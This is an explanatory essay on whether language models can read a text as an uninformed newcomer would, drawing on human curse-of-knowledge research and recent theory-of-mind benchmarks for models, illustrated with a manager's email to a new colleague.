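# Can language models simulate an uninformed reader's perspective?

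## What does it take to read as someone who does not know?

An uninformed reader has only the text and ordinary general knowledge, without the writer's background. A patient reading a hospital letter is often in this position, and so is a new employee reading an email about work that began before they arrived. Writers tend to misjudge whether such readers will follow them, because knowing something makes it easy to overestimate what others know or will understand about it. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. Many people now paste a draft into a language model and ask whether a newcomer would follow it, or ask the model to explain something to a person who lacks the background.

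To simulate an uninformed reader, a model has to set aside knowledge the reader lacks, then work out how the reader would understand the text without it. A model that fails at both can still give a confident, sensible-looking answer, so researchers have had to build tests for these abilities.

### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the likely next word fragment. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions are good. Those numbers end up storing many facts. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes this store of facts as a side effect of learning to predict text.

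When someone uses the model, it also has an input, called its context. The context holds the user's question, earlier messages in the conversation, any documents the user has pasted in, and often instructions from the app that the user doesn't see. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the text used in training. Current flagship Claude models accept a context about as long as three copies of *Moby-Dick*, which is more than enough for a morning's conversation and a folder of project notes.

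A language model has context knowledge, which comes from the current input, and trained knowledge, which comes from training and remains whatever the input contains. Users can leave information out of the context, but they can't remove trained knowledge by typing a request.

Suppose a manager has spent the morning working through project notes with a model. In the notes, "Heron" is the team's name for moving forty customers off an old billing system. Three of the forty have contracts that rule out any change of terms. The manager drafts an email to Priya, who joined on Monday:

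> Hi Priya, could you take over the Heron accounts from Thursday? Leave the three exceptions alone for now. Everyone else goes to net 60.

In the same chat, the manager asks whether a new colleague would understand the email. The notes in the model's context define Heron and name the three customers, so the model can connect every phrase in the email to something in the notes and can easily reply that the message is short and clear. But Priya does not know what a Heron account is or which three customers to leave alone.

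A careful model may avoid this mistake by noticing that Priya never saw the notes. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found that most of the proprietary models tested rarely used information a character could not have perceived, while smaller open models routinely did. But the manager cannot tell from a "yes" whether the model noticed the gap in Priya's knowledge.

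The email also uses the phrase "Net 60," which means that a customer has sixty days to pay an invoice. The phrase isn't in the notes. The model learned it in training, but Priya, who used to work in customer support, may never have seen it.

### What changes with a fresh instance

A fresh instance is a new session of a model that receives only the text to be judged. The manager can open a new chat, paste in the email alone and ask what a reader could not work out from it. Nothing in the input connects Heron with billing. The model can infer that Heron has accounts and is perhaps a customer or a product, but it has no way to find the three exceptions. It does not need to pretend, because it lacks the same information as Priya.

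The fresh instance still understands "net 60", because trimming the input removes context knowledge but not trained knowledge. Trained knowledge can even lessen the first problem for the model. After training on thousands of business emails, it may guess from "accounts" and "net 60" that the project concerns billing, whereas Priya would be stuck. The fresh instance can also make the opposite error. If somebody explained Heron to Priya on her first morning, it will flag a problem she does not have.

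A new chat may also contain information that the reader lacks. Some apps let the model save notes in one conversation, then insert them into the next before the user types anything. In Anthropic's example, a preference that a user states on Tuesday is already in the context of a new conversation on Thursday. A saved note about Heron would carry over the same way. A manager could also accidentally reveal what Heron is by asking the new instance whether Priya will realise that Heron is the billing move.

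There is little direct evidence on how much better a fresh instance judges. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them under several conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. Reviews in a fresh session, with only the finished text, scored 28.6%. A second review in the session that had produced the text scored 21.7%, and that difference held in the average over repeated runs. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh-session score to show a difference. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses the data, also finds no significant difference between a fresh-session review and a single review in the original session.

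One type of planted error is close to the manager's question because it concerned how a reader might misinterpret the text. Fresh sessions caught 19% of these errors, and single same-session reviews caught 18%. This is one author's experiment on one model, and Song had to discard a run whose records could not be verified. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that separate checkers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-critique, but gives no figures. The stronger argument for using a fresh instance is that a fact missing from its input cannot leak into its output.

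It also permits a better question than "is this clear?". Mintlify describes a document-writing routine in which Claude first writes five to ten questions that readers would realistically ask. Each question then goes to a new instance that sees only the document. For the manager's email, one question might be which customers Priya must leave alone. The new instance could not answer it from the email, which would reveal the gap without anyone having to judge clarity. The instance would correctly answer a question about "net 60", but the manager would not learn from that whether Priya knows the term.

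### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

The manager could ask for help with Priya in several ways that sound alike. Researchers test these separately and get different results.

| Task | What the manager might ask |
| --- | --- |
| Saying what another person knows | Does Priya know what Heron is? |
| Speaking or acting as that person | How would Priya reply to this email? |
| Predicting where a reader will struggle | Which parts of the email will hold Priya up? |
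| Writing so that the reader understands | Can you rewrite the email for Priya? |

Saying what Priya knows is a theory of mind task. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to predict what they will do. This task is the easiest to score because the answer follows from two facts, that she joined on Monday and that she has not seen the notes.

Replying as Priya is harder in one way. Given a role prompt (an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person), the model has to keep the hidden fact out of everything it writes, without a question about Priya's knowledge to remind it. If the simulated Priya replies that she is looking forward to the billing work, that is a leak, meaning the use of knowledge the simulated person could not have.

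A person who can tell you that Priya has never heard of Heron will normally take that into account when speaking to her. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that we should not assume the same of language models. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent.

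Their simplest demonstration is a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move for 100 rounds. A win scores 1, a tie 0, and a loss −1. Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. But it scored 0.97 points per round less than the best possible play, about as badly as choosing moves at random. If it had acted on its predictions, the shortfall would have been about 0.05. The models in this experiment are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gap between what models predict and how they act among the problems with theory-of-mind tests.

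A similar split appears in newer models when the knowledge comes from training. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who, according to the prompt, had never heard of certain obscure but real items. When two models were each asked 96 direct questions about whether they knew an item, the simulated respondents never claimed to. In a separate experiment with the same kind of instruction, five models rated real items with a good record about a third of a point higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names. The design could not rule out that some of this difference came from how the names look. Still, asking a simulated reader whether it knows something is a poor way to find out whether that knowledge is affecting its answers.

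Predicting where Priya will struggle takes more than a list of what she does not know. Not knowing when Heron began makes no difference to her, but she could wonder whether "leave the three exceptions alone" means "do not change their terms" or "do not contact them at all", even though she knows every word in it. Where readers struggle depends on what they skip, what they guess and which wrong guesses satisfy them. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that models struggle to "unknow" things, which makes it hard to get them to reproduce the trouble that less knowledgeable people have. They argue that it is also hard to get models to attempt a problem by a wrong method that a person might realistically use. They present both as open problems for the field and do not test either experimentally.

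A good diagnosis does not guarantee a good rewrite either. The model might identify Heron as the obstacle and then define it with another internal name, or add so much background that Priya misses the Thursday deadline. Conversely, a model that habitually spells out names and dates may produce an email that suits Priya without having represented anything about her. A high score on theory-of-mind questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will explain things well, and we can infer little from a good explanation about whether the model could play a convincing novice.

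### Simulated and true ignorance

If the manager tells the model to read the email as someone who has never heard of "net 60", the manager is asking for simulated ignorance, in which the model acts as if it did not know something it knows. True ignorance means that the information was in neither the input nor the training. The fresh instance is truly ignorant of what Heron means to this team, but it can only simulate ignorance of "net 60".

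The two terms come from *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasting. Researchers would like to test how well a model predicts events by using past events, because the outcomes are already available, but the model may have read about them in training. One proposed fix is to tell it, for a question about the 2024 US presidential election, to use only what was known before January 2023. If this worked, a model's forecasts would be about as accurate on events it was told to forget as on events that happened after its training ended. Across nine models, forecasts were clearly more accurate on the events the models were told to forget, and the instruction removed only about half of the advantage.

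For a model to truly lack some knowledge, it has to be trained without it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on historical text with a knowledge cutoff of 1913. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, worked with Talkie, a model trained only on English text published before 1930. They point out that training limits what such a model knows, so the limit does not depend on role-play.

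Neither model would be much use to the manager. A model trained only on text up to 1913 has no knowledge of email, and it would fail to understand things that Priya understands easily. A model is a good stand-in for her only if it lacks the same knowledge she lacks and responds to the gap as a person would. Yakura and colleagues give a similar caution in their own field, where they note that talking to a model trained on old text does not establish what people of the time believed.

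For this reason, a simulated reader, a model set up to answer as a human reader would, should be judged by how well its answers match what real readers understand. Ignorance matters only as a means to that match, so a truly ignorant model that flagged the wrong sentences would fail. An experienced editor knows far more than the audience but can often still say where readers will get lost, and a model that did the same with all the notes in its context would succeed.

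Checking this means giving the email to actual newcomers and asking them which accounts they are taking over, which customers they should leave alone and how long the others have to pay. Questions like these make up a comprehension test, which measures what readers understood, not how clear they found the text. Readers can misunderstand a text they find clear. Priya, for example, might think Heron is a customer, find the email clear and work on the wrong accounts.

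Many studies of simulated people lack that comparison. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they measured no real respondents with low knowledge, so their results show that the models departed from the instructions, but not how far the ratings were from those such people would have given. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who has little context to see whether they could follow it. The manager could do the same with the email if someone else on the team joined too recently to have heard of Heron.

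## How well do people imagine not knowing something?

A manager who has spent months on a project may misjudge what someone new to it will understand, with or without a language model's help. Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, researchers tell only some participants a fact, then ask them to predict what the others would say. If the predictions lean towards the fact, knowing it has biased them.

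### Knowing how the story ends

The best-known early experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read 150-word passages about unfamiliar events. One passage described the war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, but left out how it ended. The students estimated the probability of each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some read only the passage. Others also read a sentence that presented one of these outcomes as the real one, and for most of them that sentence was false.

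Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The first group gave a Gurkha victory a 21% chance, while students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 38%. Across all the events, students rated an outcome an average of 10.8 percentage points more likely when they believed it had happened.

Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. Neither figure was reliably smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment, so the instructions removed less than a fifth of the effect and possibly none of it. Li and colleagues gave models a similar instruction, asking for forecasts based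 only on what was known before a certain date.

The students also rated the importance of each detail in the passage on a seven-point scale. One detail was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, and students who knew no ending rated it 4.3. Students who were trying to ignore a British victory also thought they would have seen that this detail mattered. A writer who knows what a clue in a text points to could likewise overestimate how obvious it is to readers.

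Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it also affects people's memories of their own opinions. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*,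 repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of d = 0.12. The other failure has a similar title and reports its main result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent. Hundreds of papers have studied hindsight bias with other materials and methods, so the evidence for it doesn't depend only on these experiments, but the size of the effect clearly varies.

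### A formula for the curse of knowledge

Economists often assume that a well-informed person can work out what a less informed person will think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested this assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), which also gave the bias its name, suggested by Robin Hogarth.

Fifty-one business students first predicted the 1980 earnings per share of eight real but little-known companies, using reports that stopped at 1979. Later, other students saw the same reports with the true 1980 earnings added and guessed the first group's average prediction. They earned money for coming close.

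The true earnings should have made no difference to these guesses. If you know everything another person knows and more besides, the best forecast of their forecast is simply the one their own information supports. Camerer and colleagues modelled departures from this rule as a weighted average:

> prediction = w × informed estimate + (1 − w) × uninformed estimate

The weight w measures how far the prediction shifts towards what the informed person knows. At w = 0, there is no bias. At w = 1, the person predicts as if everybody shared their knowledge.

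Suppose the uninformed students predict that a company will earn 20 cents a share, and it actually earns 80. A student who has seen the true figure guesses that the others predicted 50. That guess is 30 cents above the uninformed prediction, and the true figure is 60 cents above it, so w is 30/60, or 0.5. A guess of 35 cents would give a w of 0.25.

The same calculation would work for the share of newcomers who understand "net 60", if someone has measured what newcomers actually understand. It becomes unreliable when the informed and uninformed estimates are close together, because dividing by the very small difference between them magnifies even a small error in the guess.

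The informed students' guesses usually fell between the two estimates. A separate group made the same guesses without seeing the 1980 earnings, and their answers were scattered around the right figure with no consistent bias. This suggests that knowing the earnings caused the informed students' bias, rather than a general difficulty with guessing what other students would say.

Some of the informed students worked alone. Others, in groups of nine, traded an asset that paid out the uninformed students' average prediction, so a trader swayed by the true earnings would misprice it. The traders' guesses were about half as biased as those of students working alone, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues suggest that the less biased traders influenced the rest, since they tended to know they were less biased and made slightly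 more than their share of bids, offers and trades.

### Larger errors outside the laboratory market

The most quoted demonstration of the curse of knowledge comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford. She asked some people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and others to name the song. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, but the listeners heard only knocks. *Tappers and Listeners*, a short online account, says the tappers expected listeners to name the song correctly 50% of the time, but they did so only 2.5% of the time. A popular retelling reprinted by The Pastor's Workshop puts the number of songs at 120, which would mean about three correct guesses.

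The gap is very large, but we can't tell from these two figures how much of it comes from knowing the song. People who did not know which song was coming might also have overestimated how easy it is to recognize a song from its rhythm. Fischhoff's study and the one by Camerer and colleagues both included uninformed participants for comparison, so their smaller effects are easier to interpret.

In a study closer to teaching, *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would need to learn tasks on a mobile phone, then an unfamiliar device. According to a summary by OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. An expert who makes this mistake may leave out steps that a beginner needs.

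### The violin experiments

Psychologists have also looked for the curse of knowledge in false-belief tests, which ask what someone will do when they are wrong about the facts. Researchers now give these tests to language models too. Adults normally find them easy, so *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) used a more sensitive version. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and leaves the room. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants then give the probability that Vicki will look first in each container.

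Vicki has no idea that anyone has touched her violin, so knowing its new location shouldn't change participants' estimates of where she will look. But participants who knew it was in the red container gave a 34% chance that she would look there, compared with 23% among participants who knew only that Denise had moved it somewhere. Participants who knew it was in a purple container, in a spot where Vicki had no reason to look, showed no clear bias. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases people mainly when it points to something the other person might plausibly do.

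The follow-up work mostly found a smaller effect, though people sometimes cite it as finding none. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of the experiment with 3,074 participants in total. The effect was clear in two versions and borderline in a third. Combining all seven gave d = 0.20, less than half the 0.47 they calculated from the original results. They call this a failure to replicate because the original study, with about 50 people per condition, had little chance of detecting an effect so small.

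They also raise doubt about what the task measures. In one of their experiments, the story said that Denise rearranged the containers but never mentioned her moving the violin. Participants still gave the red container a fairly high rating, so knowing the violin's new location cannot explain all such ratings.

Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, then ran three more experiments with 1,308 participants and estimated the bias at about d = 0.31 overall. To test whether the bias shrinks when the other person seems less like oneself, they asked some participants to predict the behaviour of a dog. In the largest experiment, the bias was about as strong for the dog as for the people.

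The bias in this task is therefore probably real, but too small to show that adults are very bad at tracking what others believe. The task is also easy, because the story concerns a single fact and makes it clear that Vicki was out of the room. A manager writing to Priya has to notice unprompted that Priya lacks a fact, and may have dozens of facts to check.

Boaz Keysar and colleagues studied whether people consider what another person knows without being asked to. In experiments published from 2000 onwards, a participant moved objects around a set of shelves, following instructions from someone on the other side. Some compartments were closed on the speaker's side. If the participant could see three candles and the speaker could see only the two larger ones, "the small candle" had to mean the middle-sized one. Participants often looked first at the smallest candle and sometimes reached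 for it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt point to other studies, which track attention from moment to moment, where adults quickly use what they know about another person's beliefs, particularly in live conversation. Someone writing for an absent reader doesn't have the help of a live conversation.

### Why knowledge gets in the way

One explanation is that people fail to suppress their own knowledge when they try to think as someone else. Farrar and Ostojić describe another, which psychologists call anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from their own view and adjust it but stop too soon. Either process could produce a w of 0.5 in Camerer and colleagues' formula, so the formula can't be used to distinguish them.

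A third possibility is that people mistake how easily something comes to mind for how widely others know it. Susan Birch, Patricia Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017) found that students who had already seen a set of questions, without the answers, gave higher estimates of how many peers would know the answers than students who had not seen the questions. They had never learned the answers, so familiarity with the questions alone must have raised their estimates. The manager has typed "Heron" so often that it may no longer look like a code name.

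Fischhoff favoured another account, in which people immediately fit a new fact into everything else they know about the subject, so they have no separate record of their earlier view. He thought people do this so naturally that they may not notice the new fact has affected them. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* gives this idea some support. It describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis and colleagues, in which people estimated values for a set of objects and later tried to recall their estimates. The estimates they recalled shifted towards the true values even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind.

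In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) tested the inhibition account directly. In their first experiment, 131 students went through the same 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered the questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one without studying. As the students learned the answers, their estimates became less accurate on average, and they became worse at telling hard questions from easy ones.

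The students relied less on their own experience as the rounds went on, whereas they should have relied on it more if a failure of inhibition were to blame. In the first round, a student who struggled with a question had a useful sign that others would struggle too. By the third round, the students knew most of the answers, so they had largely lost that sign and had nothing equally good to replace it. In other experiments in the series, Tullis and Feder reduced people's reliance on their own knowledge, but the estimates did not become more accurate.

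Trivia questions are much simpler than a text, but the result suggests why ignoring what you know may not be enough. A manager could ignore what they learned from the project notes and still not know which sentence Priya would get stuck on.

### What helps, and what does not

Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which people were just as biased after being explicitly warned about the bias or told to focus on the other person's perspective. Rewards for accuracy didn't help either. Hinds tried several techniques to make experts' predictions more realistic, with little success.

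*Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, is the most thorough test of whether trying to take another person's perspective helps people understand that person. In its 25 experiments, people predicted such things as strangers' emotions and their spouses' opinions, and some were told to adopt the other person's perspective. This made their answers less self-centred but no more accurate, and it sometimes made them more confident. Talking to the other person did improve accuracy. None of the experiments concerned understanding a text, but the pattern fits that of Tullis and Feder, in that people who rely less on their own view still need information about the other person's.

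Feedback can supply that information, but not all feedback does. Camerer and colleagues told some of the students working alone the correct answer after every guess, and this did not reduce their bias. Each answer was a single number about one company, and a student could learn little from it about how the uninformed students would judge the next company.

In *Teaching Writers to Anticipate Readers' Needs* (1992), Karen Schriver had students read a flawed text and predict where readers would have trouble. The students then read a transcript of someone thinking aloud while trying to understand it. After a series of these exercises, they were better at predicting readers' problems in new texts, and they improved more than students taught with ordinary methods such as audience analysis and comments from classmates. A writer who knows the right meaning would struggle to invent such mistakes,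 whereas a transcript shows the wrong guess a reader made and the phrase that led to it.

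## Can models keep track of who knows what?

To judge whether Priya will understand the email, a model has to work out that she does not know what Heron is. Researchers usually test this ability with stories in which one character misses something that everyone else, including the model, has been told.

### False beliefs and altered stories

In a false-belief task, such as the one about Vicki's violin, a character is wrong about a fact. Here is another example:

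> A bag is full of popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced false-belief tasks in 1983 to find out when children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one such task, you know that a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, but Sam has only the label to go on. The right answer to "What does Sam think is in the bag?" is chocolate, because the label would lead her to believe that. Anyone who answers "popcorn" has used their own knowledge in place of Sam's.

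In 2023, Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. For his tests, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about the level of six-year-old children, according to Keller and Eisenmann's review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

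Tomer Ullman responded the same year by making small changes to such stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label should no longer mislead her. GPT-3.5 still answered as if it would. It seemed to have learned which answer usually goes with stories of this kind. Keller and Eisenmann also describe a later defence of the models by Pi and colleagues (2025), who traced many of these errors to poor knowledge of the physical world. A model may not infer that someone holding a transparent bag can see what is in it. When the story stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared.

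Developers have since trained models to write out their working before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests whether these reasoning models can handle altered stories. It uses new stories with Ullman's kinds of alteration, because the originals may now be in the training data. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without reasoning all got full marks on the ordinary false-belief task. On ten of the fourteen questions about altered stories, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning and 7 out of 10 without it.

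In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it and then reads the words "nike shoes". He knows the label is false because he packed the box. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find answers they could already reach, and probably does not give them a new ability.

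No model solved the other four questions, although GPT-5 got half marks on two of them. Two of the four involved transparent containers, and in the other two, objects were on top of things instead of inside them. In one of these, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. The intended answer is that Adu will see the flower when he comes home, but Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and predicted that he would look on the chest. The study gives no human scores for these stories, and some people might also expect Adu to look first where he left the flower.

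Ordinary false-belief tasks no longer reveal much about the best models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task. The models answered most questions of the older kinds correctly 90% to 100% of the time, and two of the newest, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored over 80% across all the tasks. The models did worst on questions about what another person can perceive, with a median score of about 20% on questions with four options. That fits the explanation Pi and colleagues gave for the transparent bag, although the models in *CogToM* had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

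A correct answer can also hide a mistake about someone's beliefs. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is away. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box but is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. When the researchers had models list every character's beliefs in 895 stories, the best F1 score was 61.6%. The models had particular trouble working out which facts each character had access to. However, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference answers, and the researchers chose it by comparing its work with human answers on only 21 stories. Some apparent errors may therefore be disagreements between models.

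### Stating what someone knows and using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use what they can say about a character's knowledge. Each of their 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story does not mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to infer that she can't see through the can. Three questions follow:

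- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50%. The paper first appeared in 2024, and a later version includes models up to GPT-5. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the 21 models:

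| Model | Is the person aware? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The other fifteen were older or smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen series, along with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5. Nearly all the large models had the same pattern of scores.

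GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the last question, far worse than guessing, because it usually judged people like Mary unreasonable for failing to act on something it had correctly said they did not know. The wording may explain part of this, since a model could take "reasonable" to be about the result, and buying mouldy crisps is a bad result whoever is to blame. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have that ambiguity, so GPT-5's fall from 98.5% to 64.4% is better evidence of a gap.

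In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same answer when told to think step by step. Its reasoning covered the danger of the snake at length, but not whether the neighbour could know the snake was there.

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of helping three of the models. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score on predicting what people would do from 49.5% to 62.8%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. A prompt that included the model's own answer about what the person knew helped much more. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting what people would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging whether their behavior was reasonable. GPT-4o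 and Llama 3.1 405B also rose above 80% on prediction, but stayed below 50% on judging reasonableness. When predicting what people would do, the models could often use the relevant fact if the prompt included it, but did not reliably take it into account otherwise.

### Characters who know too much

In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether models recognize, without being told, that a character's knowledge matters. The title refers to the theory that humans, unlike other apes, can work out what others know and intend.

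In one test story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside someone who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911. Mark has not seen the injured person, so the correct answer is that he will look for the dog. The test has 500 such questions, based on summaries of stories by human writers.

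A second test uses 1,000 longer stories. In half of them, a character says or does something that depends on knowledge they could not have. The model has to decide whether each story is consistent, and find the faulty sentence if it isn't. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| | Correct next action | Sound stories accepted | Faulty stories caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 92 | 10 |
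| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 93 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67 | 28 | 86 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 69 | 88 | 48 |
| Humans | 92 | 82 | 70 |

GPT-5.4 missed nearly three quarters of the faulty stories. Gemini 3 Pro flagged most of them, but it also flagged 72% of the sound ones, so its objections would be of little use to an editor. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored close to Claude 4.5 Opus on the next-action questions. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open models, from the Llama, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 families, scored between 47% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

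The human scores come from only two people, who answered 50 questions on each test. The material is also fiction, and a writer who mentions a bleeding stranger usually intends for someone to find him. A model that has read many stories therefore has some reason to choose the 911 call. The two people presumably knew this too, but it rarely misled them.

When Yang and colleagues told the models to pay attention to what each character knew, scores on the next-action questions rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points, and the best reached 85%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models do not understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. But a model with no such understanding would gain little from the instruction. The improvement fits the results from SimpleToM, where models also did better once something drew their attention to a character's knowledge.

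Longer reasoning brought no clear improvement in these tests, although it helped Claude with altered false-belief stories. The type of question may explain the difference. A question about what Jake believes directs the model's reasoning to his beliefs, but when the question is only what Mark will do next, a model can reason at length about the injured person without considering whether Mark has seen him. On one such question, DeepSeek R1 produced roughly 2,100 word fragments of reasoning and still chose the wrong answer.

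### Predicting people and adapting to them

In all these tests, the model answers questions about people in a story it takes no part in. Riemer and colleagues object that such tests don't measure whether a model adapts to people, since models could predict an opponent's moves in rock, paper, scissors and still fail to beat them.

One possible explanation was that the models treated their predictions as unreliable, so Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move. It still scored 0.24 points per round less than the best possible play. A simple program that learned only from the results of earlier rounds fell short by just 0.08. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly against an opponent that always made the same move, while predicting that move correctly only 64% of the time. Against an opponent that reacted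 to its moves, it fell short by 0.91 points per round. How well a model predicts an opponent's moves is therefore a poor guide to how well it adapts to them, and vice versa.

Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough when people want only information from a model and will make the decision themselves. By this standard, prediction would be enough for a manager who asks whether Priya knows what Heron is. If the manager asks the model to rewrite the email, the model also needs to act on its prediction.

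More recent models adapt better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play rock, paper, scissors against programs of increasing sophistication, the most advanced of which accounted for its opponent trying to predict it. GPT-5 adjusted to each and outperformed the human participants. In a second game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect, GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, though GPT-4.1 caught up when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own. These results counter the claim that language models can't adapt, but players in both games learn after every round whether they chose well, while a model explaining something in an email gets no such feedback.

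*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a game in which the right move depends on who knows what. The model is one of four players, split into two teams. It reads a description of people putting objects in containers, moving them, and entering or leaving the room. It then learns which player must name the contents of a container. Before that player answers, the model can tell a player something, ask a player something, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and a correct answer earns the team a full point. The model should therefore tell a teammate about a change they missed, pass when the teammate already has the right answer, and ask when it may have missed a change itself.

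Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, including models from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. When they had to act without first writing out any reasoning, most older models did little better than chance. Some recent ones matched people at noticing that a teammate had missed something. Across those scenarios and matching ones in which the teammate had seen everything, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 98% of the time.

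Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse when the teammate had left the room but still had the right answer. In one scenario, a teammate sees someone put an orange in a bag and then leaves. Nobody touches the orange, but the model gave up half a point to tell the teammate about it. Across scenarios that tested whether it could distinguish a teammate's true beliefs from false ones, it was right only 60% of the time. A model that treats readers this way would explain things they already know.

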